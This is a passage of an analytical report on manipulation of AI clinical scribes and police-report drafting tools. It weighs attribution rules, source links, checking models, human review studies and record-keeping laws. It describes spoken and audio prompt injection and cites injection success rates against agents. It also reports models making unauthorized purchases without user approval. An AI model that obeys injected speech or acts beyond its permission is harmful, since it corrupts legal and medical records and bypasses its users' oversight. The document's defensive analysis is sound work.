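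Attribution helps with lies, background speech and spoken instructions, but it does little about emphasis and nothing about computed sound that has already put false words in the transcript. The vendor could partly enforce attribution by requiring the examination section to draw only on the clinician's words. In the telephone calls, that rule would have kept the patient's description of a rash out of the examination findings, unless the clinician had read it back aloud.

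Notes written this way are longer and sometimes awkward, and a wrong speaker label leads to a note that states as fact that the wrong person said something. The summaries that Ramnath and colleagues checked often presented a speaker's claim as fact, so there is clearly room for improvement. Comparing the same model with and without an attribution rule would show how many of these errors the rule could prevent.

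A source link connects a sentence in the draft to the words in the recording that support it, and identifies who said them and when. To create one, the software numbers each turn in the conversation and stores when it was spoken. The drafting model cites the numbers of the turns it relies on as it writes, and the software turns them into links. A reader who doubts a sentence can then go straight to its source instead of searching the recording.

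The link to the transcript should also open the recording. If adversarial audio made the recognizer write words that nobody spoke, the transcript would seem to confirm them, but the reader would hear the mismatch in the recording. The reader would also hear when words came from a television.

Links have two weaknesses. First, the model may link a sentence to a passage that is on the same subject but doesn't support it. Hossain and colleagues asked their models to cite the supporting turns for each sentence they added, but removed the citations before scoring, so their results don't show how often the citations were right. Second, a statement omitted from the summary has no link to follow, so the museum director in the earlier example could check every link without finding Owen's objection.

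### A second model that checks the draft

A second model can compare each sentence in the draft with the transcript and flag any that the transcript doesn't support. This should catch invented referrals, drugs nobody mentioned and tests recorded as done when the clinician had only planned them. It can also check for things in the transcript that the draft left out.

Hossain and colleagues tested the second direction. Their method builds the concept graph from the transcript, lists the concepts already in the draft, and marks a concept as missing if the draft contains neither its name nor anything sufficiently similar. It then gives a model the first two passages that mention each missing concept and tells it to add a short factual sentence wherever a passage supports one.

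In every test, the revised notes included more of what the clinicians had documented. The largest gain was from 27.1% to 34.2% of the therapists' claims, and for GPT-5 Pro the share rose from 43.4% to 46.6%. On average, revision recovered about one claim per note. Asking the model to take a second look with the full transcript recovered less, so the checklist itself helped.

The additions also made the notes longer and less selective. For the rehabilitation sessions, the therapists' notes supported 26.3% of the claims in the AI notes before the additions and 22.0% afterwards. A checking model still found support in the transcript for 75.0% of the 4,703 added claims. The rest were either inventions or the checking model's mistakes, and the researchers couldn't tell which. The graphs were too incomplete to use for removing the unsupported sentences.

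A check of this kind might have put Owen's objection back into the museum summary, because it would have detected that the double charges were missing. But if the microphone had picked up a medical claim from a television drama and the first draft had sensibly left it out, the check would add it to the clinical note. An instruction to write short factual sentences could also lead the model to drop "the patient reports". And the model receives only the first two mentions of a concept, so a later correction might not reach it.

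Checking for unsupported sentences is more familiar but also has limits. In the August 2026 census of clinical notes, the share of possible errors that a checking model confirmed depended heavily on how strict its instructions were, so the instructions may matter more than the choice of model. A checker that receives the transcript could also follow the same spoken instruction as the drafting model, though this should be less likely if the two models are different.

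Each check adds cost and delay. The method that Hossain and colleagues tested requires one graph and two further model calls per note. They used a cheaper model to build the graphs for GPT-5 Pro because GPT-5 Pro was too expensive to use for that step.

### Discounting emphasis, and the problem with rank

Salience cues need a different defence because a statement that contains them may be true, correctly attributed and supported by the recording. Evron and Schneier cite recommendations from CloudSEK, an AI security company, to watch for excessive repetition and give repeated content less weight. They also suggest discounting stock phrases such as "key takeaway", favouring consensus over fervour, and weighting statements by the speaker's role. They give no measurements for any of these measures.

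A rule against repetition could work against a patient who mentions chest pain three times because the doctor keeps changing the subject. A rule against stock phrases would penalize honest signposting. Such rules should therefore make a point less prominent rather than remove it.

Role weighting makes sense when role reflects knowledge or authority. A pharmacist's statement about a dose deserves more weight than a visitor's, and only some people in a meeting can approve a budget. But rank is a poor guide to an objection's importance. If Marta were Owen's manager, role weighting would push his warning about the double charges even further down the summary. A junior nurse who notices that a consultant has named the wrong drug would have the same problem. The people best able to steer a meeting tend to be senior, so the defence could further strengthen their version of events.

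A better rule would use speakers' roles to decide who can confirm a decision, order or finding, but not which concerns to include. Favoring consensus has much the same drawback as favoring rank, because it can leave out a lone objector's concern.

Changing the summarization method may work better than adjusting weights. In tests on parliamentary debates by Cunningham and colleagues, summarizing each speech separately helped speakers in the middle of a debate, while telling the model to treat everyone equally did not. Separate summaries require more model calls, and the benefit in ordinary meetings is unknown.

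Evron and Schneier also mention consistency thresholds. For example, a system could generate five summaries and keep only the points that appear in most of them. This would remove many one-off inventions, but it would also remove an objection raised in the meeting if only two of the five summaries included it. Showing the meeting owner where the summaries differ would be safer.

### A drafting model that can only draft

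The most dependable way to limit the damage from a spoken instruction is to give the drafting model no ability to send messages, place orders or alter other records. The software that displays or prints the draft should also treat it as plain text, which would help against attacks like the one HiddenLayer described.

The success rate of prompt injection against AI agents depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1%. They worked much better for a later model, Opus 4.8, when it controlled a web browser, reducing the success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%, according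 to VentureBeat.

Vendors that want the software to take actions can require the user's approval first. OpenAI tested a policy that tells its models when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. On workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions, the policy reduced the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks tested for misjudgments in general, not just responses to injected instructions, but they show that a model can still act without permission when the rule is only another instruction. Software that blocks the model's orders until the doctor clicks a button gives a firmer guarantee.

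This defence makes the system less convenient, because a doctor who has just agreed a blood test with a patient has to approve the order herself, and a meeting owner has to send out the tasks. A false sentence can also still do harm in a note or police report, where the text is the product.

### Why most alarms would be false

Rare manipulation makes even a very accurate detector hard to use. Take an illustrative example with one million consultations, of which ten involve manipulation. The detector catches 99% of manipulated consultations and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

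true alerts = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 1,000 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to investigate, staff would spend more than 800 hours finding ten real ones, and they would probably stop taking the alerts seriously long before then.

Laboratory results can hide this problem because researchers often test detectors on roughly equal numbers of clean and altered recordings. If Chen and colleagues tested their attention detector this way, its figures imply a false alarm rate of about 1.9%. Among the million consultations, the detector would catch nine of the ten manipulated ones and raise about 19,000 false alarms. Only about 0.05% of its alerts in the clinic would be correct, compared with 98% in the test.

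Requiring two detectors to agree can greatly reduce false alerts. If two detectors like the one in the example made unrelated errors, there would be about 100 false alerts and still nearly ten true ones. In practice the errors would often be related, because a noisy room or an unusual voice might trigger both. Another option is to make alerts quick to check by placing a small mark beside each doubtful sentence, with a link to the recording. Each check takes a few seconds, whereas automatically deleting every sentence flagged by a single detector would remove 1,000 honest statements for every planted one.

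### Why a filter can't catch a plausible lie

A filter that receives only the transcript cannot distinguish a lie from a true statement made in the same words. If two patients tell their doctors, in identical words, that they have never had a bad reaction to penicillin, and one of them is lying, the filter gets the same input both times and so flags both patients' statements or neither.

The recording adds tone and hesitation, but patients can sound nervous for many reasons, and a confident liar or someone who is mistaken may sound normal. An injection filter isn't designed to catch a plausible lie, because it checks for speech that tries to direct the model or sound that a computer has altered.

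Catching the lie takes information from outside the conversation, such as a pharmacy record, a blood test or another witness. A scribe with access to the patient's history could flag an earlier note that lists a reaction to penicillin. But the earlier note might be wrong, so the doctor would still have to ask the patient.

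## Human review, and the records that allow later checking

Vendors and police departments respond to most concerns about false sentences by saying that a person checks and signs every draft. The City of Boulder, for example, says that Draft One narratives can contain mistakes, but that an officer reviews and approves each one. It also warns that drafts can be worse when several people speak at once. Officers are also less likely to remember exactly who said what in those situations.

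### What a reviewer can catch

Some errors, such as a statement that an officer turned into a frog, are obvious even to a reviewer who doesn't remember the incident, but others are harder to catch. For Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol*, an officer in Arvada, Colorado, demonstrated Draft One by taking a call from an intern who pretended to report a stolen vehicle. The software wrote the surname "Martines" as "Martinez", although the intern had spelled it out, and changed "vape pen" to "bank pen". The officer caught both mistakes, but he had just finished the call and a reporter was watching. At the end of a busy shift, "Martinez" would be easier to miss than "bank pen" because it looks like an ordinary name.

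An error about who spoke is harder to notice, because somebody did say the words and the sentence makes sense. If a draft presents a neighbor's accusation as the officer's own observation, the officer has to remember where the information came from to catch the error, and people often remember a fact after they have forgotten who told them.

A draft may change the emphasis without stating anything false. A spokesperson for the Arvada police told Westword that when a suspect threatens to kill an officer's family, Draft One may write only that the suspect was upset about the arrest. An officer who received that threat will probably add it back, but has less reason to notice when a draft leaves out half of a suspect's explanation.

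Departments usually have a second check. Heber City's police chief told the Park Record that a supervisor, and then the records staff, would catch a faulty report. These reviewers can find gaps and contradictions, but they weren't at the scene, so a plausible sentence from the wrong speaker looks the same to them as a correct one.

### Supervisors and experts in blind tests

In 2026, Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and former police officer, and several colleagues tested how supervisors judge police reports. They recruited 92 officers of sergeant rank or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. The officers rated 80 reports from an earlier randomized trial without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, 20 of the reports had been written using the AI tool Draft One. The reviewers completed 354 evaluations,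 an average of between four and five per report.

The reviewers could not tell the AI-assisted reports from the others. Given one of each, they would have picked the AI-assisted report correctly half the time. They also approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%. That rate matches earlier estimates of how many reports supervisors approve at the first attempt, and it suggests that the reviewers weren't simply approving everything.

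The AI-assisted reports nevertheless scored lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). If Draft One made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Adams told the ACLU's readers that the effect was equivalent to a report dropping from roughly the 50th percentile to the 36th.

This is moderate evidence. Adams and colleagues report six separate ratings, and if six independent ratings had no real differences, the chance that at least one would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold is

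1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

The other ratings give some support, because all six were lower for the AI reports. The chance of all six differing in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.031 if the ratings are independent. They probably aren't, since a reviewer who dislikes a report is likely to mark it down on several measures. The accuracy rating also reflects how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not how many errors it contained.

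The experiment suggests that supervisors wouldn't become suspicious of a report just because it came from a machine. It doesn't measure how often they would catch a distorted report, because it used ordinary reports that no speaker had deliberately distorted.

The more favorable results that Axon cites come from its own study, *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*.

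| | Adams and colleagues | Axon |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 80, including 20 written with Draft One | 118, half of them written with Draft One |
| Source of the reports | A randomized trial | Agencies that share data with Axon |
| Reviewers | 92 police supervisors | 24 experts in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion |
| Evaluations | 354 | 236 |
| Accuracy | Lower with Draft One (p = 0.038) | Not rated |
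| Other significant differences in ratings | None reported | Higher for terminology (p = 0.033) and coherence (p = 0.019) |

Axon's reviewers scored completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence, each from 1 to 5. Completeness came closest to accuracy, but it measured whether the narrative included the relevant facts, not whether they were true. The gains were also small. The average for coherence, which included grammar and spelling, rose from 3.75 to 4.05. Because Axon tested five ratings, its significant results call for the same caution as the significant result on accuracy.

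In Axon's study, officers who used Draft One may have differed from those who didn't. For instance, they may have been more interested in technology or handled simpler incidents. Axon selected similar types of incident to reduce such differences, but random assignment does this better. Boulder cites Axon's results on the same page as its assurance about accuracy, but the results can't support that assurance.

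Supervisors may think better of the software when they know their officers are using it. For *Writing at the speed of hype*, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed one agency after a randomized trial. The agency's supervisors thought reports had become better and more complete, and 48% of the officers who had used the tool said it saved them time. But Adams said in *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an episode of the podcast Just Science, that the trial's data had shown no time savings. A department that relies on its staff's impressions could therefore be wrong about both speed and quality.

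### How a draft can change the reviewer's memory

Checking a draft against memory works only if reading the draft doesn't change the memory. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report of it that was either accurate or contained false information. The false information significantly impaired participants' memory of the incident and influenced their view of it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

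The researchers tested two safeguards: having participants look actively for errors in the report, and showing them body camera footage. The journal abstract describes the safeguards as largely effective, while the team's conference summary, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), more cautiously calls them "partial protection".

The participants had only read about the incident. The effect may be weaker for an officer who was there, because the officer has more to compare the draft with and can request it within minutes. But an officer who attends several similar disputes in a week could easily confuse their details, and a confidently worded paragraph might lead the officer to accept the wrong ones. Both safeguards also take time, and most departments buy the software to save time.

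The director of the Utah defense lawyers' association told the Park Record that people who compare notes tend to absorb each other's observations, so an officer could end up testifying to observations that came from the software.

Adams argued on Just Science that writing a report is a way of thinking, so officers who only review one will probably remember less later. Adams left patrol almost ten years ago and still gets calls from friends about incidents that Adams can't recall and never wrote up. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, worries that an officer in court a year after a homicide might say that the AI wrote the report and "I signed it".

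Quinn also said that investigators who write their own reports have to ask how they know each fact, and whether it came from direct observation or from an informant with an agenda. A reviewer can approve a paragraph without asking this about any sentence in it, including sentences that came from manipulated speech. These are the views of experienced people rather than measurements of officers' recall, but they fit the results of the memory experiment.

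Adams suggests using AI only for the middle of the work. The officer starts with an outline, rough notes or a spoken account, the model turns it into clear prose, and the officer then reviews every sentence. This resembles Stanley's proposal for recorded narration. Adams's method would keep a bystander's remark or a television out of the draft unless the officer chose to mention them. But the draft would also lack true details that the officer missed, such as the color of the getaway car in Oklahoma City.

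### Sentences planted for the officer to find

Axon's Draft One has a setting, which departments can turn on, meant to make officers read the draft. It adds obviously false sentences after the officer accepts a draft, and blocks copying or submitting the report until the officer removes them. Axon's examples include an international spy network that turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels, and a game of rock-paper-scissors that determines the suspect's fate.

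In Security Management's *AI Meets Incident Reports*, an Axon product manager said that the company isn't trying to expose any officer and only wants "speed bumps" that get people to read everything in detail. Fort Collins turned the setting off and instead tells officers that they are responsible for the report's accuracy. Westword found in 2025 that Arvada and Westminster had also turned it off, while Frederick and Wheat Ridge were using it. Heber City's chief told the Park Record that he hadn't known about the setting.

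The Summit County Sheriff's Office in Utah had six deputies try Draft One for 90 days. Sergeant Skyler Talbot told the Park Record that the office would need the setting if it adopted the product, because the setting forced deputies to read and correct each draft. Deputies saved less time with it on, and the office decided the software wasn't worth the money. This is one small trial, but it suggests that some of the time other departments save may come from less careful reading.

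The planted sentences test whether the officer has read far enough to find something absurd. A stranger who knew nothing about the incident could pass. An officer can remove the squirrels without remembering who mentioned a gun or playing any of the recording, and one who knows about the setting can skim for the sentence that doesn't belong.

A harder test would swap two speakers or alter a believable detail. But if the officer missed the change, a false statement would enter a legal document, so the software would have to undo it before submission. Running the test on staged incidents would be safer, because a missed error couldn't hurt anyone and the department would still learn which kinds of errors its officers overlook.

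A department can also require officers to change a minimum share of the draft's words, set between 10% and 40%. Deleting the planted sentences doesn't count towards the minimum, but moving words around and filling in the bracketed blanks do. In a 400-word draft, an officer could reach the 10% minimum of 40 words by describing a car and a driver's license in the blanks, while leaving a wrong attribution uncorrected. If the draft is accurate, the rule might push an officer to change sentences that were right.

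Such safeguards can also fail for technical reasons. According to EFF, Axon told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had let officers get past the guardrails at least three times.

### Clinicians reviewing their own notes

Doctors at UC Davis Health found omissions in draft notes of their own visits, so clinicians can find errors when asked to look. That doesn't show how carefully they would read the same drafts between appointments. The August 2026 census didn't test how many scribe errors clinicians catch before signing.

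Some scribe errors should be easy for the clinician to recognize. A doctor who has just finished a telephone call knows that no physical examination took place, and will see the mistake on reading a heading for one. A missing remark from a patient's wife is harder to notice, because the doctor has to think of something that isn't on the screen.

Time limits how much checking is realistic. Adams, as the ACLU quotes him, cites a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues in which scribes saved about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled patients, with no reduction in after-hours work. If a clinician sees 20 patients in those eight hours, the saving per patient is

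13 × 60 / 20 = 39 seconds.

Spending an extra minute checking each note would therefore take more time than the scribe saved. A clinic could still decide the scribe was worthwhile because it lets doctors look at their patients instead of a keyboard, but it could no longer claim that careful review takes no extra time.

Patients who can read their own notes provide another check on them, but most suspects and witnesses can't check a police report this way. The check works best when an error has harmed an honest patient, since a patient who gains from a false sentence has no reason to report it.

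### What it takes to trace a disputed sentence

Reviewers will sometimes miss an error, and someone may dispute the sentence months later. In the earlier example, a neighbor told an officer that Dean kicked a parked car. If the report contains only "Dean kicked the car", Dean's lawyer needs several records to find out why it leaves out the neighbor.

| Record | What the lawyer can learn from it |
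|---|---|
| Audio | Whether anyone said the words, and in whose voice |
| Transcript with speaker labels | Whether the software misheard the words or gave them to the wrong person |
| First AI draft | Whether the drafting model left out "the neighbor said" |
| Edits | Whether the officer removed it, and at what point |
| Model version and instructions | Whether the same transcript would produce the same sentence again |

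If the first draft contains "the neighbor said" and the final report doesn't, somebody removed it during editing. If the first draft lacks it but the transcript labels the neighbor correctly, the drafting model left it out. Without the first draft, the lawyer can't tell which happened, and an officer who deleted the words can blame the software.

The audio is the most important of these records because every later one depends on it, and reviewers can detect a false transcript only by checking it against the audio.

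To find out whether a particular remark affected the draft, an expert could generate the report several times with the remark and several times without it. The expert would need the same model and the vendor's instructions, since a newer model might handle the remark differently.

Vendors treat their instructions to the model as trade secrets. On Just Science, Adams pointed out that an AI-written report is produced from three things: the officer's material, the vendor's instructions and the underlying model. The last two are hidden even from the officer who signs the report. Adams accepts that companies have an interest in protecting their work, but doubts that it should outweigh the public's interest when someone's liberty depends on the report. A court could protect both interests by letting an independent expert run the system under a confidentiality order.

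### What Draft One keeps

In July 2025, EFF reported that Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version. The officer copied the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed.

Axon deliberately chose not to store the draft. At a roundtable about the product, an Axon product manager said that storing it would create "more disclosure headaches" for customers and attorneys' offices, and that officers wouldn't have to worry about extra copies. Another Axon representative argued that nobody expects officers to save every version they type in a word processor.

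EFF replied that a word processor holds one person's work, whereas a Draft One report combines text from Axon's software with text from the officer. This is the better argument because when an officer types a report alone, everybody knows who wrote a false sentence, so the earlier versions matter less. The product manager's concern about disclosure was real for Axon's customers, but a defendant would need the material they would have had to disclose.

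According to a privacy document from Axon (2025), the company compares generated drafts with the reports that officers submit and stores the results. In a statement to Ars Technica, reproduced in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon defended the product's safeguards, including human decisions at crucial points and transparency about its use.

EFF's finding about the first draft is now partly out of date. Axon scheduled a retention option for December 2025 in response to new legislation, and its May 2026 guide describes how it works. The setting is off by default. When a department turns it on, the software keeps the unedited text the officer saw before inserting it into the report. It doesn't save the officer's later edits, so an investigator can compare the draft with the final report but can't see the steps in between.

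A department can set Axon's evidence system to delete drafts automatically when it deletes the recordings they are based on, or to keep the drafts indefinitely. Axon warns departments not to choose automatic deletion if they must keep reports longer than evidence. In Axon's records system, redacting a narrative to seal part of a case deletes the whole original draft unless someone has saved a copy.

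The audit trail records who requested a draft, which recordings they used, whether they added narration, the statement they signed, the incident type, and the charge level. If a department blocks AI drafts for felonies and an officer relabels a case as a misdemeanor to get one, an auditor can see the change. The entries Axon lists don't include the model's version or instructions.

Even finding the reports used to be difficult. In 2025, police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list of reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because each contained a disclosure that staff could search for. Axon's 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers every officer in a department, so an auditor no longer has to search one user at a time.

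### Keeping or deleting a consultation

Police departments have reasons to keep body camera footage even if no one drafts a report from it. A consultation recording is usually made only so the scribe can write the note, and some vendors delete it soon afterwards. Deleting it protects patients' privacy but removes the best evidence of what they said.

The privacy case for deletion is strong. Patients talk to doctors about sex, drugs, abuse and their relatives, and a recording captures it all in their own voices. In the HiddenLayer case, an attacker could have reached two weeks of consultation transcripts, or about 26 times as many if the vendor had kept them for a year. Patients who expect a recording to be kept for years may also leave out something their doctor needs to know.

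Deleting the recording makes it harder for people to dispute the note later. Suppose the son in the earlier example says that his mother can't manage her money, the scribe misses her quiet reply, and the doctor signs the note without noticing. If the recording is gone when the family argues over her finances two years later, the note is the main evidence of what happened in the room, and it contains only the son's view.

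A clinic could keep the recording until the patient has had a few weeks to read the note, then delete it unless somebody has objected. The clinic could then check an error that the mother noticed promptly, but the recording would be gone if nobody looked at the note until the dispute began. Alternatively, the clinic could use the source links to keep only the passages that support each sentence in the note. That exposes less of the conversation, but the mother's reply wouldn't be saved, because the scribe never used it.

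Keeping the software's first draft usually adds little to the privacy risk, because most of its content is already in the signed note. Comparing the two would show whether the clinician or the software introduced a disputed sentence, but not whether anyone in the room said it.

### Disclosure laws and prosecutors' policies

In October 2025, California became the second state, after Utah, to require police to disclose when they used AI to help write a report, according to Ferguson's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*.

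California Penal Code section 13663, in force since January 2026, requires a police report written fully or partly with AI to state this prominently and name each program used. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage went into the report. Under the law, the draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat a sentence the officer deleted as something the officer said.

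An earlier version of the bill, published by the California Legislature, would have required agencies to keep every draft and the software to retain every change the officer made. The final law covers only the first draft. Amendments also narrowed the audit trail, according to the legislature's analysis of *SB 524* (2025).

Even so, the law helps Dean's lawyer much more than disclosure alone would. In California, the lawyer could compare the first draft with the final report and see whether "the neighbor said" had disappeared during editing. If the draft lacked the words too, the lawyer could use the audit trail to identify the recording to check. In a state that requires only disclosure, the lawyer would know to distrust the report and could find the neighbor in the footage, but might be unable to prove whether the officer or the software had dropped the attribution.

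Neither approach handles what an officer says while preparing the draft well. California's audit trail must identify any audio and video footage used to create a report, but Draft One doesn't store the officer's narration. If an officer falsely narrated that a suspect had reached for a weapon, the claim would appear in the first draft as a finished sentence. A lawyer could show that nothing in the footage supported it, but couldn't recover the officer's original words.

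Elsewhere, departments can often decide for themselves whether to disclose AI use. Axon recommends a disclosure, but Fort Collins leaves it out of its reports, according to Security Management. Ferguson describes officers who pasted AI text into reports they presented as their own work, so their chiefs couldn't tell which reports involved AI.

King County prosecutors, whose area includes Seattle, took a stricter position in September 2024 and refused to accept narratives written with AI. According to *Generative Suspicion* in Criminal Legal News, they had seen a Draft One report that wrongly placed an officer at a crime scene. Chief Deputy Prosecutor Daniel Clark warned of devastating consequences if an officer testified to such an error. The office also expected officers to miss some errors in review because the errors were so small. It said the refusal applied "for now", and EFF still cited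 the policy in July 2025.

If officers follow the policy, nobody's speech can manipulate a drafting model, because no model writes the report. But the policy gives prosecutors no way to recognize an AI draft that an officer submits anyway. Experienced supervisors did no better than chance at this, and there is little reason to expect prosecutors to do better. To enforce their refusal of AI drafts, prosecutors would need the department's usage records. Officers also lose any true details that the software would have added.

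Keeping records helps only if somebody looks at them. Ferguson writes that plea bargains settle more than 95% of criminal cases, so in most cases a court never tests the report against the footage. A department could make the check easier by automatically comparing the first draft with the final report and sending the differences to both lawyers. Dean's lawyer would then see within minutes if the officer had deleted "the neighbor said". If the model had left those words out of the first draft, the comparison would show no change, and the lawyer would still have to play the recording.
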